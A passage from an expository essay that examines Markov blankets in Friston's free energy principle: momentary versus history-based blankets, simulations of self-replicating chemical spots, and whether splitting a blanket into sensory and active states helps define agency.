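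Heins and Da Costa suggest that large systems may be more likely than small ones to have a Markov blanket. In general, the blanket depends on sums of products, each of an entry of Q and an entry of Π. If interactions are local, most entries of both matrices may be zero. Two non-zero entries are then rarely multiplied together, and the probability that any given sum is zero approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

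One difficulty with this argument is that a blanket requires the sum to be zero for every pair of an external and an internal variable. In a system with 10,000 variables, where each row of Q and each column of Π has five non-zero entries in random places, about 99.75% of the sums have no non-zero terms. But 100 internal and 9,000 external variables form 900,000 pairs, so we would expect over 2,000 pairs to violate this condition. Spatial structure could reduce that number, since local interactions should cause violations mainly near the boundary.

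A more serious difficulty is that a zero in Π already means that two variables are conditionally independent given all the others, so assuming that Π is mostly zeros assumes most of the independence we hoped to derive. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the argument depends on prior assumptions about real systems, and they leave checking those assumptions to future work.

They also consider nonlinear systems, where the circulation between two variables can change with the state. In these systems, a missing influence implies conditional independence only under further conditions, mainly that the circulation between two variables depends on those two alone. They think this is plausible for neighbouring cells or animals in a group, but the inference can fail if a third variable can alter the circulation between two others. They conclude, much as their opponents do, that influence and the presence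 of a blanket are not related in a straightforward way in general.

### A test on self-replicating spots

All of these systems are linear or nearly abstract, but Pearson's simulated spots, mentioned earlier, are recognisable objects. The Gray–Scott model produces them from two chemicals: a substrate, which flows in from outside, and an activator, which turns the substrate into more activator. The spots are about 20 pixels in radius on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024. The internal state is the average concentration of activator in the core, and the external state is the average concentration in a ring 24 pixels wide. The main candidate for the blanket is the pair of net flows, or fluxes, across the edge.

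The net flow of substrate was always inward and that of activator always outward, but neither flux meets the flow equations' definition of a sensory or an active state. Those definitions concern which side influences a flux, not which way the chemical moves. Diffusion depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so the inside and the outside each affect both fluxes. A spot that uses up its substrate faster, for example, draws more of it in.

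The same fact makes each flux a collider, which is why knowing the fluxes raised the dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Suppose the inner and outer concentrations were independent, each with a variance of 1, and we measured their difference with an error that also had a variance of 1. Given that measurement, the two concentrations would have a partial correlation of 0.5, because if the difference is fixed and the inner concentration is high, the outer one is probably high too.

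A linear measure can hide this effect. The two concentrations in the simulation had a correlation of about −0.24, and fixing their difference pushes the correlation upwards, towards zero. This may partly explain why the linear partial correlation was only −0.19, as if the flux were partly acting as a blanket. Pearson's nonlinear estimate doesn't have this problem. Conditioning on the fluxes raised it in all 20 random subsamples tested. Pearson also sorted the spots from a separate set of simulations into 20 groups with similar fluxes, and 17 of the groups showed more dependence than the whole population.

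Pearson ruled out several simpler explanations. Adjusting for the number of nearby spots did not remove the dependence, nor did comparing each spot only with itself at other times. A second method of identifying spots gave almost the same result, with a rise from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. However, in a subset of touching spots that the second method had to separate, the fluxes reduced an already small dependence.

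If two averages are dependent given the fluxes, the full concentration patterns they summarise must be at least as dependent, provided that the regions over which we average don't themselves depend on the concentrations. This supports using averages for the internal and external variables, but a different description of the boundary could still separate them better. One that added the average concentrations in a band of the surrounding mixture did. The table gives the remaining dependence, in nats, between the inside and a ring beyond the band, given the fluxes and these averages. For comparison, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size placed where there was no spot.

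| Width of band, in pixels | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(Negative values are estimation noise.) A band about one radius thick separates a spot from what lies beyond it, but an even thinner band does the same for a patch of mixture with no spot in it. The separation therefore comes from diffusion. The spots only make the dependence extend about 8 pixels further.

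Sakthivadivel has proposed a weaker notion of a blanket, and Pearson asks whether approximate separation of that kind would be enough here. It would be for the thick band, where less than 0.01 nats of dependence remain, but not for the fluxes. Among the linear examples, the counterexample with strengths of −⅔ narrowly fails the same standard, with a remaining dependence of about 0.012 nats. The loop with a partial correlation of 0.0012 meets it, with less than a millionth of a nat.

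Pearson also lists limits that apply to the whole test. The simulation is deterministic, while Friston's theory assumes random noise. The test covers one set of chemical conditions at single instants, although a blanket may more naturally concern a system's history. Because the fluxes are effects of both sides, not states through which one side acts on the other, their failure is weak evidence about boundaries made of real sensors and actuators.

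The thick band comes closer to what Friston had in mind. Diffusion and the chemical reactions act locally, so if we divide the band into an outer and an inner layer, the outside directly influences only the outer layer and the spot directly influences only the inner one. Under the flow equations, the outer layer is sensory and the inner layer is active. The band therefore has a directed interface and, very nearly, a momentary blanket. But the layers form the chain that troubled Biehl and his co-authors, in which influence from the outside reaches the inside only by passing through the sensory layer and then the active layer. The empty disks also have such a band.

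## Does the boundary separate at one moment or only over a history?

Pearson examined each simulated spot at single instants, as a test for a momentary blanket requires. An agent that remembers anything is likely to fail such a test. If you look around a room and close your eyes, your brain still holds information about the room that is missing from the present state of your eyes. We can instead ask whether the boundary separates inside from outside once we know its whole past. This matches the directed interface better, but it changes what the boundary is.

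### A sensor with a memory

Suppose the outside is a single bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The sensor reads the outside's previous state and is wrong 20% of the time. The inside stores the sensor's previous reading, and the active state never changes. All four exclusions of the directed interface hold, since the outside affects only itself and the sensor, and the inside affects nothing.

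If the sensor now reads 1, the probability that the outside is now 1 depends on the stored reading. Suppose the stored reading is also 1. It reflects the outside two steps ago, so the outside was 1 then with probability 0.8. Allowing for a possible flip, the outside was 1 one step ago with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The sensor's present reading reflects the outside at that same step, and by Bayes' theorem it raises the probability to 0.592/0.644, or 0.919. Allowing for one more possible flip, the outside is 1 now with probability 0.835. The table shows the same calculation for both stored readings.

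| Stored reading | Outside was 1 one step ago, from the stored reading alone | The same, using the present reading of 1 too | Outside is 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.584 | 0.567 |

Someone who knew only the present reading would put the chance at 0.74. On average, the stored reading adds 0.060 bits of information about the outside, so the sensory and active states do not form a blanket at a single moment.

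Yet infiltration and exfiltration, Critch's measures of leakage in each direction, are both zero. Infiltration is zero because the next inside state is a copy of the present reading and the action is constant, so knowing the present outside state doesn't help predict the next inside state or the action. Exfiltration is zero because the next reading and the next outside state depend only on the present outside state and fresh randomness. The information in the store came in through the sensor, which now holds a new reading.

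We could repair this blanket by defining the sensor's state as its last two readings, which would make the stored reading part of the boundary. But if the inside kept a running average of all the sensor's readings, the boundary would have to include all of them.

### Keeping the whole record

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) give a general version of this repair in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, one of the 35 commentaries that Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) answer in *The Emperor Is Naked*. Virgo and colleagues argue that there is rarely reason to expect inside and outside to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often reason to expect them not to be. Under mild assumptions, however, the two are independent given the history of those states. They call the momentary blanket "time-synchronous" and the history blanket "time-unrolled".

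To see why the history works, draw the four variables once for every time step, with arrows from each step to the next. If the four exclusions hold and the noise on the outer half is independent of the noise on the inner half, the probability of the next state is a product of two factors:

p(η′, s′ | η, s, a) × p(a′, μ′ | s, a, μ)

The probability of a complete history is the product of these factors over all the steps, multiplied by the probability of the initial state. When the record of s and a and the initial states are fixed, the factors on the left vary only with the outside's history, and those on the right vary only with the inside's. The probability is therefore a function of the outside's history multiplied by a function of the inside's, so the two histories are conditionally independent. In the example, the stored reading is already in the record, so looking inside adds no information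 about the outside.

The proof uses three facts: infiltration is zero, exfiltration is zero, and the inside and outside have independent randomness. The third is needed because a coin toss shared by the inside and outside doesn't change either of Critch's measures, yet the history blanket fails because the toss correlates the two sides even given the boundary's history.

The initial states can matter for as long as the system lasts. Suppose a locksmith cuts a key to fit a lock, seals the key inside a robot and leaves the lock outside. However long we watch the robot's sensors and motors, we would learn more about the lock from the shape of the key. No influence has crossed the boundary since the robot started, so the proof still applies, but only because it holds the initial key and lock fixed.

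The same proof works for an agent in a POMDP. The rules for the hidden state and the observation form one factor, and the rules for the memory and the action form the other. The result doesn't depend on where each time step ends, as infiltration and exfiltration did. A record that skips some readings is more of a problem, because the inside may have stored one of them.

### Paths in continuous time

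Friston and colleagues give a continuous version of this result in the 2022 paper that sets out the four flow equations. They work with the probability of a whole path, the continuous counterpart of a history. Given the starting point, and with one variable in each role, the negative logarithm of that probability is

∫ [ (η̇ − f_η)²/4Γ_η + (ṡ − f_s)²/4Γ_s + (ȧ − f_a)²/4Γ_a + (μ̇ − f_μ)²/4Γ_μ ] dt

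plus terms that do not affect the argument. A dot marks a rate of change, so each bracket is the amount by which a variable departs from its flow, and unlikely paths need large departures. Once the paths of s and a are fixed, the terms for η and s contain no μ, and the terms for a and μ contain no η. Adding negative logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the probability again splits into one factor for the outside and one for the inside.

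This argument doesn't use the steady-state density, so the result holds for a growing embryo or anything else that never reaches a steady state. It also needs none of the restrictions on circulation that the momentary blanket required. It applies even to the counterexample with strengths of −⅔ from Biehl and his co-authors, where inside and outside are dependent given the present s and a, but independent given the paths of s and a and the initial states.

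Friston and colleagues also give a less sound argument from entropy. They take the uncertainty about the outside's path, given the boundary's path, to be the full entropy of the noise acting on the outside. But a working sensor reveals some of that noise, since its later readings depend on what the outside did, so the uncertainty must be smaller than they state. Their conclusion still holds because the argument from the sum above doesn't use this step.

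### A boundary that works only for an instant

They say in their summary that the inner and outer paths are conditionally independent if and only if neither side's flow depends on the other side. This is true of a boundary divided into sensory and active states, but not of every boundary.

The difference matters for Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), who define a blanket over paths from the start in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*. Before dividing the boundary b into sensory and active states, they let its flow depend on η, b and μ, and they allow no direct influence between inside and outside. They say this form guarantees a Markov blanket when the noises are independent.

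The earlier example without circulation shows that a boundary can separate the outside from the inside at one moment without separating them over a history. Its flows are −η − 0.5b for the outside (η), −0.5η − b − 0.5μ for the boundary (b) and −0.5b − μ for the inside (μ), and each noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The outside and inside are exactly independent given the present value of b, but have a correlation of about −0.05 given its whole past.

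Knowing the boundary's past as well as its present therefore makes the inside and outside dependent. When we condition only on the present value of b, two effects cancel. Past values of b pushed both sides in the same direction, which makes them positively correlated. But b is also a collider, because both sides push on it, so conditioning on it makes them negatively correlated. Fixing the whole past of b removes the positive effect and leaves the negative one. To calculate what remains, we can treat b as a noisy measurement of η + μ. The measurement reduces the variance of (η + μ)/√2 from 0.5 to √6 − 2 (about 0.449) and leaves the variance of (η − μ)/√2 at 0.5. The difference between these variances gives η and μ a covariance of −0.025, and each has a variance of 0.475.

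Sandved-Smith and Da Costa then divide the boundary, which removes this problem because no boundary variable now responds to both sides. The split therefore serves a mathematical purpose that it doesn't serve in a momentary blanket.

If the inside and outside of a linear system do not influence each other directly, and their noises are independent of each other and of the boundary's, then the only term that can link their paths comes from the boundary's own motion. That term vanishes exactly when B_ηᵀ N⁻¹ B_μ = 0. We used the same test earlier to find out whether some choice of coordinates splits a boundary into sensory and active states with independent noises. So in these systems, a boundary has a history blanket exactly when it can be split in this way.

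Having a history blanket still doesn't determine which part is sensory, since the four-variable loop and its reverse both have one.

### Can a system with a momentary blanket remember?

In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) defend the momentary blanket against the objection from memory. As they describe it, if the cells of the retina are the blanket between a surface and the brain, it seems that closing your eyes should make you forget everything you can't currently see.

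They answer that the blanket belongs to the steady-state density, which describes what we should expect once the system's starting condition no longer matters. When we learn that you saw something at a particular time, we give the system a new starting condition. The probabilities then differ from the steady state for a while, and during that time inside and outside can depend on each other even given the present boundary. On this account, every memory is a temporary departure from the separation that the blanket describes, and some of these departures last for years.

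They simulated a linear system with one inside, one boundary and one outside variable. At their default settings, its steady state has the same precision matrix as our previous example. They began with the boundary known almost exactly and everything else as in the steady state. The conditional dependence between inside and outside rose and fell in several pulses before dying away. Increasing both the noise on the inside and outside and the pull back towards the steady state made the dependence die away faster without changing the timing of the pulses. The dependence lasted longer when the inside and outside had a wider range of typical values.

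The simulation is a weak model of memory, however, because its inside and outside influence each other directly. The circulation links each of them to the boundary and, combined with the precision matrix, makes each influence the other with strength 1 at the default settings. Some of the lingering dependence may therefore come from this ongoing direct influence rather than from anything the inside has stored. Parr and colleagues note that modelling an organism often requires at least two boundary variables, one sensory and one active.

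Their general point doesn't depend on that example. A system can have a momentary blanket at steady state and still show a dependence after a known event. But that possibility doesn't show that systems with memories usually have momentary blankets. The sensor with a memory is already at its steady state, and its extra 0.060 bits persist indefinitely.

The same problem arises in Parr and colleagues' discussion of working memory. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a location on a screen, the screen goes blank, and after a delay the participant looks towards the location. Parr and colleagues say that the blanket returns if we look ahead to the next trial, because the first location is no longer relevant. But the next trial has its own location. If we sampled a long series of trials at random moments, without imposing any starting condition, and kept only the moments when the screen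 was blank and the eyes were still, the participant's brain activity would still help us predict the correct answer.

### Sensory variables made from the past

In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) accept the objection and change the definition. They point out that a blanket defined at a single moment rules out any dependence between inside and outside that comes from past events the system remembers but that no longer affect the boundary. They therefore construct sensory and active states from histories rather than looking for them among the present variables.

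They start with two processes, the inside and the outside. Two possible pasts of the outside count as the same sensory value if they give the same probabilities for the inside's next state, whatever the inside's own past has been. The active variable groups the inside's pasts in the same way, by the probabilities they give for the outside's next state. Each variable is the smallest summary of one process's past that, together with the other process's own past, is enough to predict the other's next state. Biehl and Polani similarly derived perceptions and actions from two interacting processes, but grouped present states rather than pasts.

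Suppose we record only a door, which is open or closed, and an alarm that goes off if the door has been open for the last three steps. Of the eight possible sequences of door states over those steps, seven are equivalent for predicting the alarm, so the sensory variable is a single bit that records whether the door was open at all three steps. The door's present state doesn't determine this bit, because a door that is open now may have been closed one step earlier.

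When we apply the construction to the sensor with a memory, the result depends on how we first divide the system into two processes. If we count the sensor as part of the outside, the sensory variable is the sensor's present reading, as we would hope. If we count it as part of the inside, the sensory variable is the state of the outside bit, because the next reading depends on that state. The active variable is constant in both cases. Rosas and colleagues take the division as given, so their method can find the channels between two things but can't determine where the boundary between them lies.

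The construction works in discrete time and doesn't assume that the system is in a steady state or that its next state depends only on the present one. Rosas and colleagues show that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, although at worst the summaries have to contain everything about both pasts. This generality is useful for analysing data, but it means that having a causal blanket can't distinguish an agent from a door alarm.

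A proper perception–action loop requires the further assumption that, once we know both pasts, the next states of the two processes are independent of each other. The histories of the sensory and active variables then separate the two processes, for the same reason as in the unrolled graph. The assumption fails if one coin toss determines the next state of both, because no summary of the past can explain why they match.

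### A boundary with a past

The history blanket suits agents with memory, but it is a different kind of boundary from a membrane. A membrane consists only of things that exist now, while a history blanket also includes everything that has happened to those things. Two bacteria whose receptors and motors are in exactly the same state can therefore have different history blankets, because one has just left a patch of food and the other hasn't.

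Separation over a history is harder to test than separation at one moment. A record of twenty binary readings can take more than a million values, so a researcher can't compare inside and outside separately for each one. In practice, the researcher has to assume that only the recent past matters, or that a simple model describes how the past matters.

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) describe each variable by its value, velocity, acceleration and so on, all at the same instant. If the path is smooth enough, these numbers determine the path around that instant, so a state that includes them stands for a path. They don't assume a steady state, but they do assume smooth noise, and when the flow is nonlinear their equations are accurate only over short times. The method wouldn't help with our sensor, because between jumps all the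 derivatives of its reading are zero, whatever it read before.

### What happens to beliefs

Defining the boundary over a history also affects the claim that an agent's internal states encode beliefs about the outside. In the momentary version, Da Costa and colleagues pair each blanket state with an expected outside state and an expected inside state. In their example, what falls on the retina and the direction of the eyes together correspond to an expected scene and an expected pattern of activity in the visual cortex. If those were the only blanket states, everyone with closed eyes pointing the same way would have the same expected scene, whether they had just been looking at a kitchen or a railway carriage.

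Friston and colleagues similarly define the belief as the probability of the outside given the present sensory states, and treat this as equal to its probability given everything about the agent. The two are equal when there is a momentary blanket, but not in the sensor with a memory. When that sensor reads 1, the probability given the sensor alone is 0.74, whereas the probability given both the sensor and the store is 0.835 or 0.567, depending on what the store holds. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is 0.060 bits, the same amount by which the momentary blanket fails.

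In the restated claim, each path of the boundary has a corresponding most likely path of the inside and a probability distribution over paths of the outside. Friston and colleagues interpret the inside's path as encoding that distribution. *On Bayesian Mechanics* allows beliefs to be encoded by either internal states or their trajectories, and lists "path-tracking" and "mode-tracking" as separate applications of the theory.

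Earlier work treated anything with a blanket as having beliefs by definition. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa instead count something as a thing if it has a blanket over some period, and call it *cognitive* if its most likely internal path, given the boundary's path, also encodes the correct distribution over external paths. The sensor with a memory has a history blanket but is not cognitive by this definition. Its internal path never includes the latest reading, so two records that differ only in that reading give the same internal path but different probabilities for the outside.

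It would be generous to say that this device has a belief based on its history, even if we ignored the latest reading. Over an hour, the inside's path lists nearly every reading the sensor has taken, but at any moment the inside holds only one. After a long run of 1s, the record supports a probability of 0.872 that the outside is now 1, while the sensor and the store support only 0.835. A device that had to choose an action now could use its present state but not its path. To act on what the record supports, it would need an internal state that summarises the record, as the belief of an ideal planner in a POMDP does. A history blanket doesn't guarantee that the inside has such a state.

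## What the split adds to an account of agency

The sensor with a memory has sensory states, internal states and a history blanket, but few people would call it an agent. Biehl describes agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and gives soap bubbles as an example of non-agents. Splitting a blanket supplies candidates for perception and action, but not goals. It also doesn't determine which side is the agent, as we saw with the bacterium and the pond.

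### Exchanging inside and outside

We can see why by exchanging η with μ and s with a throughout the flow equations. The noise terms, which are not in the table, are independent before and after the exchange.

| Original | After the exchange |
|---|---|
| dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) | dμ/dt = f_μ(μ, a, s) |
| ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) | da/dt = f_a(μ, a, s) |
| da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) | ds/dt = f_s(a, s, η) |
| dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) | dη/dt = f_η(a, s, η) |

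The order of the variables inside the brackets makes no difference, so the right-hand column contains the same four equations from bottom to top. Anything that follows from these equations alone is therefore true of both sides. Take Friston's argument that the active and internal states climb towards the particle's most frequent configurations. If σ stands for the external and sensory states together, and we again leave circulation aside, the same steps give

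f_σ = Γ_σ ∇_σ log p(η, s, a)

If the bacterium behaves as if it knew where it was among the pond's hidden states, the pond also behaves as if it knew where it was among the bacterium's.

In the loop where each variable drives the next with a gain of 0.8, moving every label two places round the circle swaps η with μ and s with a but leaves the equations unchanged. No criterion based on the dynamics could therefore identify one half of this loop as an agent and the other half as its environment. This symmetry is appropriate for two people talking, since each is an agent and part of the other's environment. But for a bacterium in a pond, we need a condition that the bacterium meets and the pond doesn't.

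The equations also require none of the influences they permit, so four variables that never affect each other satisfy them.

### Influence in both directions

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) propose a condition that rules out such disconnected systems. An agent's *empowerment* is the influence of its actions on its later observations, and its *plasticity* is the influence of its observations on its later actions. They suggest that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both are greater than zero.

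To measure empowerment, they start from the directed information from actions A to observations O:

I(A → O) = Σ_i I(A₁, …, A_i ; O_i | O₁, …, O_{i−1})

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation, once the earlier observations are known. Plasticity uses the same kind of sum in the other direction, from observations to actions. We can calculate either quantity for one agent in one environment. We can also take its largest value over a set of possible agents (for empowerment) or environments (for plasticity).

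Suppose a room is so draughty that a thermostat's next reading depends only on whether the heater was on. The reading is warm with probability 0.9 if it was on and 0.2 if it was off. A thermostat that heats exactly when its last reading was cold has a plasticity of 0.60 bits per step but an empowerment of zero, because its past readings already determine its actions, so knowing the actions doesn't improve a prediction of the next reading. A thermostat that does the wrong thing 10% of the time has an empowerment of 0.15 bits per step.

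It seems wrong that a fault should turn a thermostat into an agent. We could instead measure the influence the best possible controller would have, which is 0.40 bits per step. But that figure depends only on the heater and the room, so every controller connected to them would get the same score. Plasticity has a similar problem. Abel and colleagues note that it is zero in any deterministic environment, and suggest that measuring how observations affect an agent's limited memory or beliefs would avoid this.

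The condition doesn't break the symmetry either. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, so if both are positive for the agent, they are positive for the environment too. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player's actions are the other's observations. Both players count as agents, as they should. But the draughty room also counts as an agent when its thermostat is faulty. Even a rock that absorbs heat by day and releases it at night might count, if we treat the released heat as its action and the jostling of its atoms makes the amount slightly random.

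These measures need a list of actions and observations, but not internal states or a Markov blanket. They therefore use the distinction between sensing and acting without the separation that the blanket is supposed to provide.

### Systems that infer their own actions

Friston and colleagues' proposal in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* depends much more heavily on the split. A *strange particle* satisfies the four flow equations, but its active states do not directly influence its internal states, even though the equations permit this.

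In an ordinary particle, the inside can respond directly to the action, so in the theory it has a belief about the outside given both the sensory states s and the action a, written p(η | s, a). In a strange particle, the action is hidden from the inside, just as the outside is, and the inside can register it only through its effects on the sensory states. The corresponding belief is p(η, a | s), which covers the action as well as the outside. In this sense a strange particle infers its own actions, which Friston and colleagues say gives it apparent autonomy or agency.

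The example of a fish illustrates the limits of what the split adds to an account of agency. To an observer, the fish is searching for food, but according to the beliefs the theory gives it, the water happens to carry it towards food. These beliefs cover the fish's movements and surroundings but not its own internal states, so it can't represent itself as the source of the movements.

Strange particles must also have negligible noise in their sensory, active and internal states, while the outside remains noisy. The earlier flow equations for a thermostat show why this matters. The controller responds to the thermometer and not directly to the current, so active states don't influence internal states. The thermometer doesn't affect the room either, so the room meets the same condition when we exchange inside and outside. Only the noise distinguishes them, because draughts and sunshine disturb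 the room, while a well-made controller is almost free of noise.

Low noise is a strange requirement for an agent. The justification is that large objects average out the fluctuations of their parts, but bacteria are small. *Escherichia coli* swims in runs separated by random tumbles, and steers by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. The thermostat therefore fits the definition better than the bacterium. A rock fails for another reason. We can give it a directed interface by dividing its surface into two layers, like the band around Pearson's spots. The inner layer is then active, but it is the core's only contact with anything else, so removing its influence on the core would cut the core off completely.

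Sandved-Smith and Da Costa extend the model by putting one particle inside another. The inner particle has its own sensory and active states, and the outer particle's internal states are external to it. The inner particle can therefore have beliefs about the outer particle's beliefs, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call metacognition. Its active states can also alter those beliefs, for example by changing their precision, which serves as a model of attention.

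In this account, the *sense of agency* is the inner particle's joint belief about the outer particle's internal states and actions. Its strength is the mutual information between those states and actions. Suppose the inner particle considers two internal states of the outer particle equally likely, one encoding a 90% belief that the arm is moving and the other a 10% belief. The strength is then 0.53 bits. It would be zero if both states encoded a 50% belief.

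However, mutual information does not show which way influence runs. When a physiotherapist lifts your arm, the push reaches the arm through your skin, and your brain follows the movement without causing it. Your internal states and the position of your arm can still share a great deal of information. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa distinguish the sense of agency from agency itself, but the problem remains even if the measure describes only the sense of agency, because being moved usually feels different from moving. They predict that the measure will correlate with behaviour in an experiment where people work out which of several squares on a screen they control. Including squares that closely follow the participant's movements but are not under the participant's control would test this objection.

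### Decisions that keep the boundary going

Critch's requirement that a system's decisions help preserve its boundary depends on the split between sensory and active states. A decision rule covers only the system's next internal and active states. If the boundary were undivided, the rule would also have to cover the next sensor readings, which depend on the environment. In Critch's four-bit world, infiltration would then be a full bit per step even without a leak, because ordinary sensor readings would count as infiltration.

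A simple creature shows what the requirement adds. At each meal its food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, its sensor indicates the correct side 90% of the time, and it dies if it misses three meals in a row. The probability of missing any given three meals is:

- 0.1% if it follows the sensor;
- 12.5% if it ignores the sensor;
- 72.9% if it does the opposite of what the sensor indicates.

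All three versions of the creature satisfy the four exclusions while they are alive, but they differ in how long their boundary lasts. If we rewire a thermostat to heat a warm room and leave a cold one alone, its casing will usually last as long as before, and how long a rock's surface lasts doesn't depend on any decision.

The requirement separates the bacterium from the pond only if we read it carefully. The membrane also depends on what the pond does, since the bacterium will starve if the food runs out. The bacterium differs from the pond in that it uses the food to rebuild its membrane. This is close to the organisational closure that López-Díaz and Gershenson look for before they draw a blanket, and we need to know about the bacterium's metabolism to show that it is present.

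### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for goals more directly by testing whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as much as a valve would. But the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so they don't count it as an agent.

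In the main example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the chosen square 75% of the time and on the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while going left gets it with probability 0.30. These figures reverse if we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that has learned about either change will go left.

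The test also shows what the mouse wants. If we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that labels variables as decisions, goals or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy once they know about a change and that experimenters can alter every relevant mechanism.

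This breaks the symmetry between the bacterium and its pond, and between the thermostat and its room, because neither the pond nor the room would change its behaviour to get a different result. Alice and Bob remain symmetric because both would adapt.

But under this test, an existing thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They treat most reinforcement learning systems in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally doesn't, because the policy is frozen.

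A bacterium probably belongs with the thermostat. If its motors suddenly had the opposite effect, so that it tumbled when it should have swum straight, its chemistry would most likely keep sending the same signals and steer it away from food. Natural selection could correct the mistake over many generations, but the system that adapts is then the lineage and not the single cell, just as the thermostat's designers are outside its casing. So the system that adapts may have a different boundary from the one we divided into sensory and active states.

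The method doesn't use the split to find agents. The diagram of the mouse's problem contains a decision, a position and some cheese, but no observation, so within a single trial the mouse has an action but no sensory state. It learns about the ice and the cheese from earlier trials. Whether the model needs a sensory state therefore depends on whether it covers one trial or many.

The table compares the additions for three familiar systems.

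| Condition | Uses the split? | Rock | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed interface alone | yes | yes, with a surface of two layers | yes | yes, if the blanket includes its pores and pumps |
| Plasticity and empowerment both positive | only the list of actions and observations | possibly, by a tiny amount | only if it acts partly at random | yes |
| Strange particle | yes | no | yes, if its noise is negligible | doubtful, because it is noisy |
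| Decisions maintain the boundary | yes | no | no | yes |
| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | no | no | only together with its designers | probably only together with its lineage |

Only Critch's requirement gives the answer most people would expect for all three, and it does so by asking about survival.

### A necessary condition, or a matter of degree?

Defenders of the split can reply that it was never meant to be a complete account of agency. They can say that a split blanket is necessary for agency but not sufficient, or that everything with such a blanket is somewhat like an agent and living things are more so.

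The 2013 paper only partly supports the first version. Friston lists a Markov blanket as one of four attributes of biological self-organisation, along with *ergodicity* (settling into a stable long-run pattern of behaviour), active inference and self-maintenance. This fits the idea of a necessary condition. But he derives active inference and self-maintenance from the blanket and ergodicity, so they don't exclude any more systems. In the abstract, he calls life "an inevitable and emergent property of any (ergodic) random dynamical system" with a blanket. That makes the blanket sufficient for life, given ergodicity, and he adds that the four criteria apply to almost all ergodic systems in the real world.

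Friston does hedge by saying that such systems "appear to" infer and act. His later essay *The Physics of 'As If'* explains that such language refers to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, which describes its orbit exactly at the scale that interests an astronomer. This is a reasonable defence of the language, but the same equivalence holds for the pond. The essay also defines an observer as something that possesses a Markov blanket, which again makes the blanket sufficient. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa come closer to the necessary-condition view, because they use the blanket to define a thing and require something more before they call it cognitive.

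The 2013 text better supports the second version. In it, Friston asks whether the abundance of blankets means that lifelike behaviour is everywhere. He answers speculatively with the conjecture about low-entropy blankets, and suggests that entropy could measure how lifelike a system is.

But the bacterium and the pond share one blanket, so they have the same blanket entropy. We could distinguish them by including the internal states, as Friston does when he says that systems appear to limit the entropy of their blankets and interiors. The bacterium's chemistry may well vary less than the pond does, but a stone would have lower entropy than either. Friston recognizes this problem and gives the example of a "petrified stone", which has low entropy but, unlike living things, doesn't act on its surroundings. He says living things move around among their possible states while returning to a limited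 number of them.

He suggests that solenoidal flow, which the paper largely leaves out, may make this possible. A stone at the same temperature as its surroundings has no such circulation, so this would distinguish the stone from a swimming bacterium, but not the bacterium from the pond, because the circulation runs from the pond through the receptors to the interior and back to the pond through the motor.
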